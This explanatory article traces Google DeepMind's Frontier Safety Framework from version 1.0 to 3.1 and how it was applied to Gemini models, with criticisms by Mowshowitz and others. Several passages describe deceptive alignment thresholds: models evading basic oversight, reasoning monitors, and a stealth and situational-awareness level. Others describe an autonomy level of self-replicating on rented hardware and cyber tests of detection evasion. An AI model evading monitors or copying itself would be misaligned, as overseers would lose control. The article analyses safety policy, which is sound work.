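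Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figures for models with downloadable weights and for fully open-source models add up to a similar 38.6%, so the two sides disagree more about whether the division is fair than about the amounts.

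### The ranking in late 2026

Google's models held the top three places on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 1527 (Arena, 2026). The September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 228th of 427 models, Flash 286th and Flash-8B 330th. Pro was still above the two rivals that the 0801 version had overtaken, the May 2024 GPT-4o (236th) and the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet (239th).

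## What did the first Frontier Safety Framework commit Google to, and what became of it?

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, three months after it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and days before governments and AI companies met at the Seoul AI summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar documents. In each, the company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them as its models improve, and prepares safeguards before a model acquires them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models. Google aimed to fully implement the framework by early 2025.

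### Seven thresholds in four domains

The first of the framework's three parts identifies dangerous capabilities by defining Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer mitigates that risk. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a domain, and then the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists seven levels in four domains.

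| Domain | Level | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
| Biosecurity | Amateur enablement 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat |
| Biosecurity | Expert enablement 1 | Significantly help an expert develop a new biological threat that could cause a severe incident |
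| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Machine learning R&D | R&D 1 | Significantly speed up research at a leading AI lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | R&D 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

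The last two levels are less obviously dangerous than the others. Google included them because a model that speeds up AI research could help whoever controls or steals it build models with the other capabilities on the list.

### Early warnings

The second part is testing, using early warning evaluations that signal when a model is nearing a Critical Capability Level. Google tests only at intervals, so it has to set the warning threshold low enough that a model just below it won't reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

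Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also counts gains from better algorithms. The fine-tuning interval matters because a developer can improve a model considerably after the main training run.

The method came from earlier work on Gemini 1.0. In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper describing a set of dangerous-capability tests that emphasized models acting as autonomous agents. According to Dragan and colleagues, the paper also explored ways to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and included expert forecasts of future capabilities. An early warning depends on estimates like these because a pass-or-fail result shows no progress until the model succeeds.

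The safety testing that Google reported when it launched 1.5 Pro mostly covered problems that arise in everyday use, which have little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in February 2024 that the company had evaluated the model in areas including content safety and representational harms, such as stereotyping, and was developing further tests for its long context window.

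### Mitigations, and when to stop

Under the third part of the framework, Google responds to an alarm by drawing up a plan from two kinds of mitigation. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, because someone who steals the weights can remove any safeguards Google trained into the model. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get the model to do. Version 1.0 ranks the mitigations of each kind on a separate scale.

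| Level | Security | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multi-factor authentication | General safety training and filters |
| 1 | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models | Safeguards against the specific capability, with periodic attempts to break them |
| 2 | No individual access to the weights outside the core research team, with exceptions for business need | Release only after testers show that the safeguards meet a target set in a safety case |
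| 3 | Individual access only through hardened, closely logged workstations | High confidence that nobody can access the capability at all |
| 4 | Weights generally out of reach of any person, on specialised hardware | – |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. At deployment level 2, the case takes into account the capability and who will have access to the model. Google acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to achieve deployment level 3.

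Google DeepMind wrote that if a model triggered an alarm before the right mitigations were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. Either course had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without adequate security, and that Google did not deploy a model at such a level without adequate safeguards. Google could therefore continue developing a model without a pause if it had another way to keep the model below the critical level until the security was ready.

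### The criticisms

Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, thought any framework was far better than none but found this one "weak and unambitious". Several of his objections concern omissions from the framework, so readers can check them against its text.

One criticism is that Google stated aims instead of making commitments. Mowshowitz, following another reviewer, Zach Stein-Perlman, correctly points out that the word "commit" never appears in the document. Google was "aiming" to test at the stated intervals and to implement the framework by early 2025. The clause on pausing is firmer, but Mowshowitz overstates it when he reads it as a promise to halt development and deployment.

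Mowshowitz also considers the testing intervals too long. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI at every twofold increase. Google's sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2.5 times larger, because developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the model's size, and 2.5 × 2.5 is a little over six. All three companies assumed that capabilities grow smoothly with compute. The longer the interval, the more a company depends on that assumption, because a sudden jump between tests could take a model past both the alarm and the critical level.

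The most serious gap in Version 1.0 was that it didn't connect its seven capability levels to its two scales of mitigation. For example, it didn't specify what security Google would require for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Google listed this mapping as future work. Until it existed, outsiders had no standard for judging whether Google's response to a warning was adequate.

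The framework also provided for little outside oversight. Google was "exploring" whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold, and how to involve independent parties in its assessments. It did not commit to publishing results. Google went somewhat further in practice. Fortune (2025) reports that it had given earlier generations of Gemini to the UK's AI Safety Institute for evaluation.

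The framework lists misalignment, the risk that an AI system itself acts against human interests, only as a possible addition. The autonomy level describes an ability that a misaligned model would need, but Google presented it as a danger of misuse by people. Mowshowitz agreed with Google that misaligned models were unlikely to pose such a threat for a while, but he was less confident and wanted the company to start checking at once. The framework also leaves out persuasion, although Mowshowitz said Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for it.

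Finally, Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were far too high. He said a model at autonomy level 1 would be "a five alarm fire", with an ability that OpenAI's framework rates as critical, the level at which a developer stops training. The early warnings partly address this objection, since Google meant to act on them before a model reached the thresholds. But that would depend on the response plan, which the framework hardly specified.

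Google explained that the framework was exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". That is a good reason not to set precise thresholds for capabilities that no model had yet shown, but a weaker reason for the lack of outside oversight, because Google didn't need better science to promise to publish its test results.

### What the later versions changed

Google published version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had already used the framework to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0, so by the company's own account, it had roughly kept to its schedule.

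Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) addressed the missing connection between capabilities and mitigations by recommending a security level for each misuse threshold. The levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, whose five-step scale ranks security by the attackers it can withstand. Google recommended level 2 for the biological and cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development and level 4 for one that automates it. Google may already have met the level 2 recommendation, because in version 1.0 it had equated the first step above its status quo with RAND level 3 or higher.

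For deployment, Google dropped the scale and required a safety case for every model that reached a misuse threshold. The company develops safeguards, tests how robust they are, and argues in the safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release, and Google updates it afterwards.

Version 2.0 also introduced two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. At the first level, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out such behaviour without further safeguards. The mitigation is an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning. At the second level, monitoring is no longer enough, and Google offered no mitigation beyond continued research.

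Other changes loosened the commitments. Google now intended to test "regularly" but gave no interval. Version 1.0 said Google would pause or take equivalent steps, but version 2.0 said only that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Google also warned that its security recommendations would do society little good unless the whole industry adopted them.

Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, which filled the gap on persuasion. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google also extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that had reached the advanced thresholds for AI research. Such a model could do harm before customers had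 access to it, particularly if Google used it to build its successor.

The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. It adds two Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. Google also raised the recommended security for the biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds to "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

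The tracked level for stealth and situational awareness has almost the same definition as the first deceptive alignment level in version 2.0. Google has therefore moved this threshold from the critical tier to the lower one, where a model needs a risk assessment but not a full safety case. But Google must now repeat the assessment periodically and cover high-risk uses inside the company.

Outside oversight has changed least. Google may bring in external evaluators, and it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both remain at Google's discretion. The new governance section is one paragraph that assigns responsibility to legal, compliance and safety reviews. It names no committee, whereas version 2.0 named three.

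### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in spring 2025, reached no Critical Capability Level, but it crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1, which concerns help with high-impact attacks. Google put a response plan in place. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the tests included capture-the-flag exercises, ranging from undergraduate to professional difficulty, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Eight further challenges tested reconnaissance, the development and use of hacking tools, and the ability to avoid detection.

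The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached neither deceptive alignment level. It lists the 2024 tests by Phuong and colleagues among those Google used to assess cyber risk.

Google was slow to publish these results. At the Seoul summit it had pledged to be open about how it carried out safety evaluations, but it released 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests. The card that later appeared was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, called its safety information "meager", Fortune reported. Google denied that it had broken its commitments and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version. That report, *Gemini 2.5*, appeared in the summer. The framework set no deadline for publishing results, so the dispute was over Google's other pledges.

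Google published a separate report on the framework's risk domains for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026 and also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. That July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that no model had yet reached a critical level, and that Google would not launch one that did if it lacked the appropriate mitigations.

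### Gemini 4 Argon

Three months later, in October 2026, Google could not give the same assurance about Gemini 4 Argon. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached its biological and cyber levels, and it released the model on the basis of safety cases. Google applied the stricter procedure without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, which is the cautious response to an uncertain test result.

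The cyber alarm had come about 18 months earlier, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the early warning system did give Google time to prepare. The models' progress in between is harder to judge because Google had changed the threshold. In version 2.0, cyber uplift level 1 meant cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. In version 3.1, it means providing enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", which the framework doesn't quantify.

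Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first offered the model to trusted cybersecurity specialists through its Fairwind Program. The program reflects a difficulty with cyber safeguards. A model that refuses to help attackers may also be less useful to defenders, who need many of the same abilities.

Whether the safety cases justified a general release depends on the evidence in them and on who judges it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks, as well as attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But Google's own governance bodies decide whether to release the model. Version 3.1 also lets them consider competitors' models, so if another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, they can conclude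 that Google's release adds little risk. That may be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the safety standard for all of them.

The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. The threshold for AI research has also become less definite. Google's example was a threefold speed-up of algorithmic progress in version 1.0 and a twofold speed-up of AI progress in version 2.0. Google now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".
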